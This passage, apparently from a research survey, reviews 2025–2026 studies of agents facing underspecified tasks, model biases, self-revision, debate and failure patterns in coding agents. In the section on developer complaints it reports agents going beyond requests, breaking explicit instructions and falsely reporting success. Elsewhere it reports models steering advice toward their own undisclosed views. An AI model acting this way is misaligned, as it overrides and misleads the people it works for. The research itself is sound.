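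Newer models have the same difficulty. In October 2026, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, reported 20,160 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna, two DeepSeek V4 models and GLM-5.3, each in four scaffolds. They took 48 tasks and made the goal, the context or the rules either ambiguous or absent. A run succeeded only if the agent completed the intended task and followed the intended rules:

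| What the instructions lacked | Success when it was ambiguous | Success when it was absent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (complete instructions) | 76.5% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| Context, such as which data source to use | 27.8% | 19.4% |
| Rules about what the agent may do | 33.7% | 0.0% |

The zero is less bad than it looks, because no agent can reliably obey a rule it hasn't been told. Agents without the rules finished 77.5% of the tasks, slightly more than with complete instructions, but always broke an unstated rule. They could have asked what was off limits, but rarely did.

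Across all the incomplete versions, agents asked for clarification in 9–11% of runs on average in three of the scaffolds and 27% in the fourth, NullClaw. Nobody replied, so agents that sensibly stopped to ask usually failed the task, which makes the raw scores unfair to cautious agents. This may also help explain why the two GPT-5.6 models came first with complete instructions and last on average with incomplete ones.

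To estimate how much replies would have helped, Huang and colleagues took each run in which an agent asked a question and replaced its result with that agent's average under complete instructions. The success rate rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only to 3.2% when the rules were missing. These estimates are generous because they assume that even one poor question would have recovered all the missing information. Most of the loss still remained because most agents never asked a question.

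### Teaching models to ask

The obvious remedy is to tell the model to ask, but a prompt may not be enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that the models they prompted either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover what was missing. They therefore use training to teach two skills separately. For how to ask, a question earns more reward the more the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer:

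reward = log P(correct answer | with the reply) − log P(correct answer | without it)

The model gets almost no reward for asking about something irrelevant. A second reward, for deciding when to ask, depends on whether the request was ambiguous, which discourages the model from asking about every request.

Needless questions take up users' time, and users may stop answering. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) built this risk into training. The researchers started with detailed descriptions of images, hid some of the details and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. The model, Qwen3-8B, could question a simulated user who knew the full description but answered only what the model asked, and who might run out of patience. The model then wrote its best guess at the full description, and its reward was the share of the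 hidden details that the guess included.

In a preregistered study of the trained model, 76 participants tried to reproduce reference images over 456 sessions. With its better-chosen questions, their images matched the references significantly better than with the original model, although they answered significantly fewer questions and spent less time.

Pictures are a favorable case because a person looking at the reference image can answer almost any question about it. But someone who reports a slow web page may not know how many queries it sends. *Asking What Matters* (2026), from Carnegie Mellon University, studies this problem using 700 underspecified software tasks. It trains a model to choose questions based on how much the missing information affects the agent's success and whether a typical user could supply it.

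Even a well-chosen question helps only if the agent uses the reply. *SWE-Clar* (2026) therefore scores an agent's understanding of the requirements separately from the software it writes. A coding agent first questions a simulated client about the software it must build. It then answers a set of questions about the requirements and, in a separate branch of the test, writes the software, which must pass acceptance tests. An agent that understood the client but built the wrong software would answer the questions well but do badly on the acceptance tests.

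## Experiments on judgement: biases, reasoning budgets and prompts to reconsider

Asking a good question can supply a missing fact, but a model with all the facts may still weigh them badly. Researchers test this by changing irrelevant details, and by asking models to reconsider and counting how many answers improve and how many get worse.

### Whether longer reasoning reduces bias

In October 2026 Kraishan tested seven models for six biases known from studies of people, using 30 short scenarios about management decisions and 12,350 calls. Each scenario has a control version that gives the facts and a second version that adds something that should not affect the choice. For anchoring, the addition is a stray number, which tends to pull people's estimates towards it. For framing, it is a description of the outcomes as gains or as losses, and for escalation of commitment, it is an earlier decision.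 The other three biases are loss aversion, confirmation bias and availability (judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind).

The model picks one of 7 or 11 numbered options, and Kraishan averages ten answers to each version. The bias score is:

s = k × (μ_T − μ_C) / (n − 1)

μ_C is the average option in the control version, μ_T is the average in the altered version, and n is the number of options. k is 1 or −1, set so that a positive score means a shift in the direction people usually err. Suppose a scenario with 11 options asks how much of a budget to spend on repairs. If a model averages option 5.0 without the stray number and 6.6 with a high one, its score is 1.6 / 10 = 0.16. The real average for anchoring was 0.163.

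Reasoning models were not less biased than models that answered without reasoning. Kraishan compared each reasoning model with a related model that answers directly, or with the same model with its thinking turned off. The reasoning model was slightly more biased in all four pairs, but the overall difference of 0.031 could easily be due to chance (p = .157). Bias also did not reliably shrink as a model reasoned more, although the analogy with slow human thinking suggests it should.

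However, the models often reasoned far less than the requested limit allowed, and two of them ignored it. This table gives the average number of reasoning tokens they actually used:

| Model | Limit of 1,024 | Limit of 4,096 | Limit of 8,192 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 (thinking version) | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

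Raising the token limit eightfold made Claude Haiku 4.5 write only 42% more, so Kraishan compared bias with the number of tokens each model actually used. This makes the conclusion sounder but limits it to averages of up to about 3,400 tokens per scenario, and only about 225 for GPT-5.1. The study doesn't show what happens when a model reasons for much longer.

Anchoring was the only bias on which the models leaned the same way as people. All seven leaned the opposite way on framing, loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment. The largest reversal was on loss aversion, and Kraishan notes that a model that maximized expected value would behave like this. If the models were doing that, part of the measured bias is a sensible choice, and we should not expect more reasoning to remove it. Anchoring is a clearer test of whether more reasoning reduces bias, and it did not reduce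 anchoring either.

One extra instruction, to restate every number in the prompt before answering, may have reduced anchoring slightly. When Kraishan added it, anchoring fell in all five anchoring scenarios, by an average of 0.015, or about a tenth of the effect. With so few scenarios, the drop narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .057).

### When wording changes the choice

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) reports a framing effect in the opposite direction from Kraishan's. In one scenario, a safe program saves 200 of 600 people for certain, and a risky one has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. The loss version describes the same safe outcome as 400 people dying for certain. Six models that answered without reasoning, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points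 less often with the loss wording. People also err in this direction.

Chandramouli and Gernand also cite a 2026 comparison of 20 models by Ge and colleagues, which found that the wording of risky choices affected conversational models but not reasoning models. That is evidence against Kraishan's conclusion, at least for framing. The results differ so much that the effect of reasoning probably depends on the scenarios and the models, and it is unlikely to be the same for every bias.

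Giving models more information had mixed effects. Chandramouli and Gernand let each model open as many as four of seven cards with details about the options, such as timing and side effects. For GPT-4.1, the gap between the two wordings shrank from 62 points with no cards to 4 points with four cards. For GPT-4o-mini, it fell from 60 to 36 with two cards, then rose to 66 with four. The reductions are hard to interpret because most of the cards counted against the risky option, which gave models a reason to choose the safe one under either wording.

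In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked seven models for advice in 240 situations, such as whether to try a treatment or make an investment. They stated the same odds in two ways, for example as an 80% chance of success or a 20% chance of not succeeding. The recommendation (yes, no or uncertain) changed with the wording in 32.4% of comparisons. The rate was 63% for GPT-4o-mini, 33% for GPT-5 and 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The recommendation flipped between yes and no in only 0.6% of comparisons. Most often, a model was uncertain when given the chance of success and said no when given the chance of not succeeding, so the wording mainly affected whether it committed to a verdict.

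In a smaller test, putting the probability into a standard form cut these changes from 34.2% to 6.7%. Like restating the numbers, this addresses the detail that causes the bias. Prompts against bias do not always help. In *CogBias* (2026), they greatly reduced the effect of option order but lowered accuracy on judgment tasks by 4.4%.

### Asking a model whether it could be wrong

Hills gives three examples of how ChatGPT-4o responded to the question "Could you be wrong?" in July 2025. In the first, the model had to assign words to two names, and it gave "home" and "family" to Sara and "management" and "career" to John. After the follow-up question, it said that the list followed traditional gender stereotypes.

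The second example was a multiple-choice question about a fictional disease. The model picked an answer and justified it by analogy with real medicine, although one of the options was "I don't know or cannot answer". After the follow-up, it pointed out that the disease appeared to be hypothetical or fictional. In the third example, it explained why having too many choices puts people off choosing. It mentioned only after the follow-up that researchers dispute the effect, which averaged almost zero in an analysis of 50 experiments.

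Hills ran each example more than ten times with consistent results, and saw similar replies from Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. This is reasonable evidence that the question draws out relevant knowledge, but it does not show that verdicts improve, because Hills did not count right and wrong answers before and after asking it. In the first example, ChatGPT-4o offered to revise the list but did not do it.

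In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) found that reconsidering often makes models less accurate. Zhang had 29 open models revise their answers without any new evidence. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, accuracy fell in 20 of 28 tests, and Qwen2.5-7B dropped from 80.8% to 72.3%. Accuracy also fell in 10 of 28 tests on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on causal reasoning.

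Some models improved a great deal, but a large overall gain can obscure new errors. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0% on the mathematics problems, even though it changed 19.1% of its initially correct answers to wrong ones. The gains far outweighed the losses because most of its first answers were wrong, and it corrected 35.0% of those.

The wording of the request also affects accuracy. Zhang tried five instructions on BoolQ with 11 models. All five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral request lowered it least. With more forceful instructions to switch answers, the number of right answers made wrong rose by more than the number of wrong answers made right.

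When models review their own work, they often spoil a right answer by finding a fault that isn't there. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of materials science, self-review by five models without a thinking mode made 342 answers worse and 233 better. Imaginary faults caused 69.6% of the changes from right to wrong. Accuracy fell most on the easy questions, where the models had more right answers to lose.

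Repeatedly asking a model to reconsider can make its answers even worse. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) reports that revisions of open-ended answers mostly helped in early rounds, while later rounds increasingly replaced right answers with wrong ones. Hills suggests asking again until the model runs out of criticisms, but collecting those criticisms for a person to read is safer than letting the model change its answer each time.

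*Room to Reconsider* reports the most encouraging results. In its experiments, a simulated user doubted every answer and asked "Are you sure?" When Qwen3-4B had at most 96 tokens for its reply, it fixed 12.3% of its wrong answers on a broad knowledge test and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones. Its accuracy fell by 1.3 points, which could be chance. With up to 1,024 tokens, it fixed 43.2% and abandoned 13.6%, and accuracy rose by 5.7 points. Qwen3-8B lost 2.6 points with the smaller limit and gained 3.8 with the larger one.

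The challenge may not have caused this gain. The models had to give their first answer as a single letter with no reasoning, so the long reply was their first chance to work through the question. They might have gained as much from reasoning at length without a challenge, but the experiment did not test this. Even with the longer limit, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the right answers it had given with at least 90% confidence.

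*Not One Belief* (2026) reports no such benefit for short factual answers. Empty challenges made models give up right answers, but neither challenging them nor asking again corrected wrong ones. That makes sense if reconsidering helps mainly by letting a model redo a calculation or an argument, because recalling a fact involves neither.

### Opposing arguments and debate

The evidence on pros-and-cons lists and devil's advocates is mostly indirect. In *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), researchers had ChatGPT accept or reject six gambles together instead of one at a time, which psychologists call "consider the alternative". With the gambles presented together, examples of how people had behaved affected its choices only when the possible gain and loss were equal. On the other gambles, where expected value favored one choice, comparing them side by side seems to have kept it from copying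 a human bias.

Advice that contradicts a model's answer is more likely to change it when it includes an argument, whether or not the argument is right. In *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026), a model answered a question and then received advice, with its own earlier reasoning still in view. Advice that only named a wrong answer made the model give up 1.9% of its right answers, and adding a false argument raised this to 20.5%. Advice that only named the correct answer led it to fix 23.3% of its wrong answers, and adding a true argument raised this to 71.4%.

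A devil's advocate would therefore correct some wrong verdicts and overturn some right ones. At these rates, arguing against every first verdict on choices between two options would raise accuracy only if fewer than 78% of those verdicts were right. The true threshold may differ, because the researchers took these rates from questions on which advice could have the most effect.

Hiding the earlier answer also made the model easier to sway, toward both right and wrong answers. Bare advice then corrected 80.2% of wrong answers but turned 27.6% of right ones wrong. A reviewer that starts fresh is less likely to keep the first verdict, but that alone does not make it more accurate.

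Multi-agent debate usually beats a single answer, but it uses far more computing, so it should be compared with other methods given the same budget. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compares a three-round debate between three small models with a majority vote among nine independent answers. Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 points on three tests but had no advantage over the vote, which used less than a third as many tokens in total.

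*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) includes two further alternatives, one longer answer and repeated self-correction by copies that cannot see one another's work. This table gives accuracy on a set of hard general-knowledge questions, with the number of tokens in brackets:

| Method | Qwen | Ministral | Llama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One answer | 57.3% (253) | 53.7% (786) | 46.0% (290) |
| One longer answer | 66.7% (619) | 70.0% (1,536) | 46.7% (1,408) |
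| Three rounds of separate self-correction | 66.7% (6,170) | 65.3% (12,831) | 47.7% (7,009) |
| Three rounds of debate | 60.7% (17,401) | 62.0% (28,631) | 45.0% (18,723) |

Debate did worse than one longer answer for all three models, and used 13 to 28 times as many tokens. The prompt for the longer answer also told the model to try several approaches and verify its work, so length may not explain the whole difference. But on hard mathematics problems, the longer answer scored only 43.5% for Qwen, compared with 58.8% for debate and 61.0% for separate self-correction.

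Several attempts at a problem can beat a single long one. In *Think More or Read More?* (2026), debate between copies of a model scored higher on school mathematics than one long chain of thought, by 4.9 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 9.9 points for Falcon3-7B. Voting over independent attempts gained the same advantage.

Larger tests have mostly produced similar results. *PACE* (2026) summarizes 5,500 runs with 23 models by Ferreira and colleagues, in which debate often tied with or trailed majority voting at equal budgets. It also cites Kim and colleagues, who found that the gains from using several agents shrank as the single model improved, and became losses once that model scored above about 45%. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports a slight edge for debate over voting, but debate's wins and losses largely cancel out.

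Debate may be more useful when the participants differ. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for uniform teams. But all these tests used questions with a right answer, and a vote makes less sense when the disagreement is about priorities.

### Weighing several criteria

When a decision involves several criteria, researchers often compare a model's choice with that of human experts. Han and colleagues tested their versions of the analytic hierarchy process, which derives weights from comparisons between pairs of criteria, on 60 legal questions. Their abstract reports significantly better alignment with expert judgments, but only one of the four models improved:

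| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4o-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary prompt with examples | 68.3% | 68.3% | 71.7% | 73.3% |
| One long instruction | 66.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% | 78.3% |
| Three-step conversation | 43.3% | 43.3% | 66.7% | 70.0% |
| Team of agents, designed by hand | 36.7% | 66.7% | 68.3% | 61.7% |
| Team of agents, designed by a model | not tested | not tested | 65.0% | 81.7% |

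GPT-4o-mini's best gain was five questions out of 60. The figures in the table measure agreement with the reference answers of an existing legal test. Han and colleagues also compared the models with the law students who had applied the method themselves, but that comparison left out the ordinary prompt, so it cannot show an improvement.

The three-step conversation produced the criteria closest to the students' for three of the four models, as judged by a language model, but it lowered accuracy for all four. Sensible criteria are therefore weak evidence that a model's final choice is sound.

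Training a model on the task may help more than improving the procedure. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* (Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues in which unmodified models were only moderately accurate when they rated options in place of experts. Further training on the task brought open models close to expert level.

Boresta and colleagues tested what happens when agents represent different stakeholders. Three copies of Qwen3.5-4B played the intake staff, the medical provider and the scheduler at a clinic, and rated the importance of patients' waiting time, the provider's idle time and overtime. At first, in all 12 combinations of role and clinic conditions, the agent gave more weight to its own role's concern than the other agents did. After three rounds of exchanging scores and arguments, this was clearly still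 true in only one combination, and the difference had reversed in three. The discussion removed the disagreement that was the reason for using three agents, whereas averaging their original scores would have preserved it.

The order of the options also had a large effect. The researchers asked agents to choose between pairs of plans for an emergency department, one with shorter waits and one that needed fewer staffed hours. Across the three roles, Qwen3.5-9B chose the same plan in both orders for only 19–26% of pairs, and the larger Qwen3.5-27B did so for 29–61%. In a separate check where one plan was better on both counts, the smaller model still chose the worse plan in 6 of 30 comparisons, always when the better one came second. The larger model never did. Both models ran with thinking turned off, which may have hurt their results, but a team that has a model score its options can easily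 swap the order and see whether the scores change.

### Advice that leans towards the model's own view

A list of considerations may also be lopsided because the model already favors one side. *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 220 questions that have no agreed answer. Fifty were software choices, such as whether a small team should use REST or GraphQL, two ways for programs to exchange data. When the researchers forced Qwen3.8-27B to choose, it picked REST. It argued strongly for GraphQL when a user asked it to, but when a user who leaned towards GraphQL wanted help deciding, it argued for REST.

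The November study covered six models, with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. After forcing each model to pick a side, Pradhan and colleagues started new conversations in which a user leaned one way or the other. Two other models scored each reply from −4 to 4, with positive scores favoring the side the model had picked. If a model's reply scores 3 when the user shares its view and −1 when the user does not, the average, 1, measures the influence of the model's own position. Half the difference, 2, measures the influence of the user's position.

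All six models could argue either side at nearly full strength, with almost no trace of their own position. They differed widely from one another when users wanted help thinking a question through. On public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra, Ministral 14B and Qwen3.8-27B mostly went along with the user, while Grok 4.6 leaned more towards its own view. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B gave no overall verdict in about 88% of replies.

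Across all the topics, the models criticized the user's position one-sidedly in 46% of replies when it differed from their own and in 16% when it matched. In 85% of the critical replies, the model did not state any view as its own. Claude Sonnet 5 stated one in 42% of its critical replies, and Grok 4.6 in 1%. One-sided criticism can be deserved, but a user who does not know that the model has taken a side may mistake the criticism for a neutral review.

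In the three open models, a probe could detect from a model's internal activity which side it favored. Pradhan and colleagues then pushed that activity away from the favored side. Qwen's average score fell from 1.29 to −1.76, so its replies favored the side it had rejected. Ministral's replies also reversed, although about half became garbled when the push was at full strength, and Muse's barely changed. So in two of the three models, the position helped determine the considerations, although a user would expect the reverse.

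Since all six models argue either side well on request, someone choosing between REST and GraphQL may get a more balanced view by asking for the best case for each in separate conversations, without mentioning a preference. Pradhan and colleagues did not test this. Their users always stated a leaning, so the study does not show how much a model's advice favours one option when the user has no leaning.

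## Records of coding agents at work

Researchers have searched tens of thousands of trajectories, the step-by-step records of coding agents' runs, to find where the runs went wrong. Most of these studies only classify what the agents did, so the results depend on who classified it and by what rules.

### Mistaken premises

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each in three scaffolds, on tasks from Terminal-Bench, where agents work by typing commands. Of 1,794 complete runs, 1,184 failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted an account of each failure. Two people then read each full trajectory and identified the decisive error and its cause. They agreed well on the causes (kappa 0.83), though working from the same draft may have raised the agreement.

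| Cause of the decisive error | Share of failed runs |
| --- | --- |
| Acting on an unverified assumption | 30.7% |
| Lacking knowledge of the subject or tool | 24.0% |
| Ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| Choosing a reasonable approach but executing it badly | 8.8% |
| An obstacle in the environment | 8.8% |
| Misreading a command's output | 4.4% |
| Continuing despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
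| Acting before basic checks | 3.7% |
| Other | 0.6% |

Zhao and colleagues class 57.9% of the decisive errors as epistemic, meaning that the agent ignored, forgot or misinterpreted available information. Lack of knowledge or skill accounts for 32.8%. Their category for premature action covers only 3.7% of failures, but an agent that acts on an unverified assumption has also acted before checking. If both count as premature commitment, it was the decisive error in about a third of the failures.

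In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to create a shared folder, /srv/shared, and control who could use it. It began its command with sudo, which runs commands with administrator rights, and got the error "sudo: not found". The agent concluded that it lacked permission, but the error meant only that sudo was not installed. Its next command was meant to create the folder without sudo and then use sudo to add a group of users. It got the same error and decided that it could not create the folder. But it had joined the two steps with "&&", which runs the second step only if the first succeeds, so the error implied that the folder now existed. The agent instead built a substitute in its home folder, set the permissions there and checked them. The check listed the owner as root, the administrator account, so the agent had probably had full rights all along.

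The median decisive error came at step 7 of a run, but the first visible sign of trouble came at about step 16. In another run, GPT-5 tried to enter a project's folder at step 2 and mistook the empty reply for success. It then built a whole website in the wrong place, and no error message appeared until step 23.

Zhao and colleagues found at least one error in 71% of successful runs. They also report that agents responded to a warning sign in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed ones. This probably exaggerates the difference, because the researchers counted responses in a failed run only until it became unrecoverable, typically around step 12.

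### Editing after too little reading

Software can also flag possible premature commitment by counting the files an agent reads before editing. Mateega, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *IDE-Bench*, gave 15 models 80 programming tasks in unpublished code, with five attempts at each. Their software labels a failed run "premature editing" if the agent read fewer than three different files before its first edit. The rule is consistent but crude, because a small fix may require reading only two files, and an agent can read ten irrelevant files and still edit too early. Mateega and colleagues do not report checking these labels against human judgment.

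Premature editing appeared in 63.0% of failed runs. Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok Code Fast 1 each had 290–352 such failures, or 73–92% of all their runs. The five strongest models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, had only 8–30 each, partly because they failed less often.

In 584 failed runs (18.4%), premature editing occurred together with "thrashing", which the software records when an agent edits one file more than four times. Premature editing appeared in 63.0% of failed runs and thrashing in 28.2%, so the two would coincide in 17.8% if they were unrelated. The overlap is barely above chance, which makes it weak evidence for Mateega and colleagues' suggestion that acting too early often leads to unproductive editing, although pooling 15 models could hide a link within some of them. Thrashing is much more clearly linked to rereading the same file more than five times.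 Those two coincided in 18.9% of failed runs, compared with about 8% expected by chance.

Models that investigate before editing succeed more often. In the same test, models that averaged at least eight tool calls before their first edit succeeded in 60.2% of runs, compared with 6.9% for those that averaged fewer than four. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) found a similar pattern in *Beyond Resolution Rates*. Among 19 agents that had attempted the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, those that typically made their first edit later tended to solve more problems (a correlation of 0.68).

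Both results compare different models, so they do not show that waiting to edit helps. Claude 3 Opus started editing immediately and an agent using Claude Opus 4.5 waited until about step 9, but the newer model is also better in other ways. In IDE-Bench, DeepSeek V3.2 made 9.3 tool calls before its first edit, slightly more than Claude Haiku 4.5's 8.7, but succeeded in only 32.8% of runs, compared with 75.5% for Haiku.

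Mehtiyev and Assunção also checked whether six of the agents adapted to the task. Each began editing at about the same step whether the fix was simple or complex. An agent that weighed whether to keep reading would read more before editing when the problem was harder.

### Staying with the first suspect

An agent can read many files and still search in the wrong place. *DISTDEBUG-BENCH* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) tested agents on 120 real bugs from distributed systems, which are programs that run across many computers. The agents had to identify the faulty code but not repair it. For each bug, three people had independently marked the faulty lines, using the original fix as a guide, and then reconciled their answers.

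One of the bugs was in ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers. The bug report emphasized the quorum, the set of servers that must agree before a change takes effect. Agents often narrowed their keyword searches to a subfolder called "quorum", so they missed the faulty file in the folder above it and settled on a coherent but wrong explanation.

Jiang and colleagues call this tunnel vision. To measure how often agents escape it, they counted "late recoveries", runs in which the files named in the final diagnosis were not among the first two source files the agent had opened. They found 26 in 124 runs (21.0%), but only 9 among the 80 successful runs (11.25%).

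That leaves 17 late recoveries among the 44 unsuccessful runs, or 39%, so agents that moved on from the first two files failed more often. The name "late recovery" is misleading, because an agent that opens the right file first has nothing to recover from, while one that moves from one wrong file to another counts as recovering. The figures show that agents usually blame code they opened early, but not how often an agent with a wrong first suspect would have succeeded by looking further.

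The bug report's wording strongly affected even the newest models. Given reports with no stack trace (a list of the functions running at the time of a crash), GPT-6 Astra found 94.8% of the faulty code when the report named the faulty function and 65.6% when it named neither the function nor its file. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that agents struggle to revise early hypotheses, but a vague report would make the search harder even for an agent without that weakness.

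### What developers object to

Benchmark tasks have no developer who can complain. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked for complaints in 20,574 real sessions recorded up to April 2026. GPT-5.4 extracted 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to something the agent had done, then labeled each one. Two researchers labeled 100 of the episodes and agreed with each other 78% of the time on average, while GPT-5.4 matched their final labels 82% of the time. Agreement on causes was lower, at 65% between the researchers and 72% between GPT-5.4 and their final labels.

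Agents misread what the developer wanted in 27.0% of the episodes. In 44% of those cases, the request left something important unspecified. For example, one developer asked for pagination, and the agent built infinite scrolling instead of page controls. In another 10.2% of episodes, the agent went beyond the request, sometimes by treating a question about the code as permission to change it.

Premature commitment was most evident when agents misdiagnosed the project, which happened in 11.6% of episodes. Acting before gathering enough information caused 41% of these misdiagnoses, but only 11.1% of all episodes. The most common complaint, at 38.3%, was that the agent had broken an explicit instruction. More information would not help in such cases, since an agent that edits a file it was told not to touch already has the information it needs.

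These shares cover only the errors that developers complained about, so they leave out cases such as a useless index that a developer deletes without comment. No cause is labeled for 26.9% of the episodes. Between February 2025 and April 2026, the shares of complaints about wrong diagnoses and overreach fell, while the shares about violated instructions and false reports of success rose.

### Failures after finding the right code

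More reading would not obviously have helped many of the failed runs in *Coherence Collapse*, by Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026). They compared the files and functions each agent read and edited with those changed in the reference fix, and recorded the first stage at which the agent missed more than half of what mattered. The results for GPT-5 differ sharply between two tests, SWE-bench Verified, which uses only Python, and PolyBench Verified, which covers four programming languages:

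| Where GPT-5's failed runs went wrong | SWE-bench Verified | PolyBench Verified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did not open the relevant files | 6.7% | 18.8% |
| Opened the files but did not read the relevant functions | 4.3% | 41.3% |
| Read the functions but edited something else | 20.9% | 8.7% |
| Edited the right functions but got the fix wrong | 68.1% | 31.2% |

Kim and colleagues emphasize the 68.1%, and other capable models had similar rates on SWE-bench Verified. But on PolyBench, 60% of GPT-5's failures came before it had read the relevant functions, so whether insufficient investigation is the main problem depends on the test.

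Kim and colleagues then used rules to sort 914 SWE-bench failures in which agents had edited the right functions. In 39.7% of them, the agent had lost its own progress. Usually it had edited the right file at least three times, but none of those edits remained in the final patch. In 97 runs it had written something close to the reference fix and later overwritten or corrupted it. One of the researchers separately labeled 100 of the failures, and these labels largely matched the rule-based ones (kappa 0.80 for the three main groups).

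In five runs, the agent produced the reference fix exactly and then made changes that broke it. The researchers submitted those five intermediate versions, and all of them passed the tests. A chatbot may similarly abandon a correct answer when a user asks whether it is sure.

But an agent can edit the right function without understanding the bug. Mehtiyev and Assunção studied 12 problems that needed only small fixes but that none of their 19 agents solved. The best agent found the right file every time, but in 10 cases it misjudged where or how broadly to change the code, often treating a symptom and leaving the cause. In one case, a chart's resolution doubled each time a user saved and reloaded it on some Macs. The agent edited four files to stop the doubling, while the reference fix added three lines to keep the doubled value from being saved. An agent may settle on such a fix because it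 stopped looking for alternatives, but researchers cannot tell that from a list of the files it opened.

### Agents that deliberate too long

Some agents reason too much and act too little. *The Danger of Overthinking* (2025) used a language model to score trajectories from 0 to 10 on how much the agent relied on its own reasoning instead of interacting with its environment. Heavy planning with little action raised the score, but so did finishing a task without checking the result. An agent that reasons for pages about a fix and never runs the test can therefore count as overthinking and still settle too early.

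IDE-Bench has a separate label, "infinite exploration", for failed runs in which an agent went more than 15 steps without trying to edit anything, and it applied to only about 7% of failures. Agents can also succeed after long exploration. Claude Opus 4.5 spent 99.1% of its steps on something other than editing and still solved 83.8% of the tasks on its first attempt. Grok Code Fast 1 had the highest ratio of reading to editing of any model, but succeeded in only 9.0% of runs.

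### What trajectories can and cannot show

Early editing is common in failed runs, but that alone does not show that it causes failure. If 63% of successful runs also made their first edit after reading fewer than three files, early editing would not predict the outcome. Even if it were more common in failed runs, task difficulty could explain the difference. A confusing bug report might prompt a hasty edit and also describe a bug that the agent could not have fixed anyway.

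Mehtiyev and Assunção found that hard problems made runs both longer and more likely to fail, which can distort comparisons. For each of their 19 agents, failed runs were 14% to 112% longer than successful ones. But when they compared different agents on the same problem, the successful ones took more steps, 44.0 on average against 39.6. Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *What Resolve Rate Hides*, likewise concluded from 2,500 trajectories that apparent bad habits, such as repeated searches and skipped checks, mainly indicate how hard a task is.

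Restarting an agent partway through a failed run gives stronger evidence. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restored the exact state of a run after a chosen step, let the agent continue from there many times, and counted how often it succeeded. This estimates the value of the run so far:

V(h_t) = P(success | h_t, steps remaining)

If h_t is everything that happened through step t, the damage done by step t is V(h_{t−1}) − V(h_t). In one run, a file search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong part of the code. The agent succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations from just before the search and in none of 32 from just after it.

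The researchers did this for 47 failed runs by Qwen3.6-27B on SWE-bench Verified, using about 331 continuations per run. In 35 of the 47, the largest drop came at or before the agent's first edit. In the four runs they read closely, the drop usually came when the agent adopted a wrong diagnosis. Of the steps with the largest drop, 81% were reads and 6% were edits. This is the best evidence in these studies that agents often go wrong while still investigating. It also suggests that blocking edits for a while will not help if the agent keeps its wrong diagnosis.

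The worst step in a run is often hard to identify exactly. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell over several steps, and no single step accounted for most of the loss. In simulations, even the full procedure identified the exact worst step only 28% of the time.

Shen and colleagues also asked four OpenAI models to mark the first mistake in each failed run. For 66% of the marks, the chance of success did not fall at the marked step. The two newest models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, also marked a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs, while a human annotator marked one in only 1 of the 10. But when the researchers tested 10 of the human marks, 5 were also at steps where the chance of success did not fall. High agreement between labelers, as in the study by Zhao and colleagues, therefore does not show that they found the cause of a failure.

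Automated labels may also undercount early misjudgments. *TrajAudit* (2026), a tool that looks for the decisive error in a failed run, found 54–57% of the human-marked errors that occurred in the middle of a run but only 19–26% of those in the first fifth. When an agent starts from a wrong idea, the run has no visible turn from right to wrong.

Even with restarts, researchers can't tell whether an agent would have succeeded if it had read more before editing. To test that, they have to change how the agent works, as Xu and colleagues did with ECLoop.

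## Experiments that change how coding agents investigate and plan

Besides building ECLoop, researchers have changed agents' instructions or given them plans, and one group tested whether agents can tell when a bug needs no fix. Nearly all of these experiments use tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent gets a real bug report and must write a patch that passes tests the agent can't see.

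### Bugs that someone has already fixed

When two people report the same bug, a programmer may fix it and close only one of the reports. An agent assigned to the other report should check the code, find that the bug is gone and change nothing. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents do this. Its benchmark, FixedBench, consists of 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks in which the code already includes the correct fix. An agent passes only if it leaves the program's code unchanged, though it may add tests, comments or documentation.

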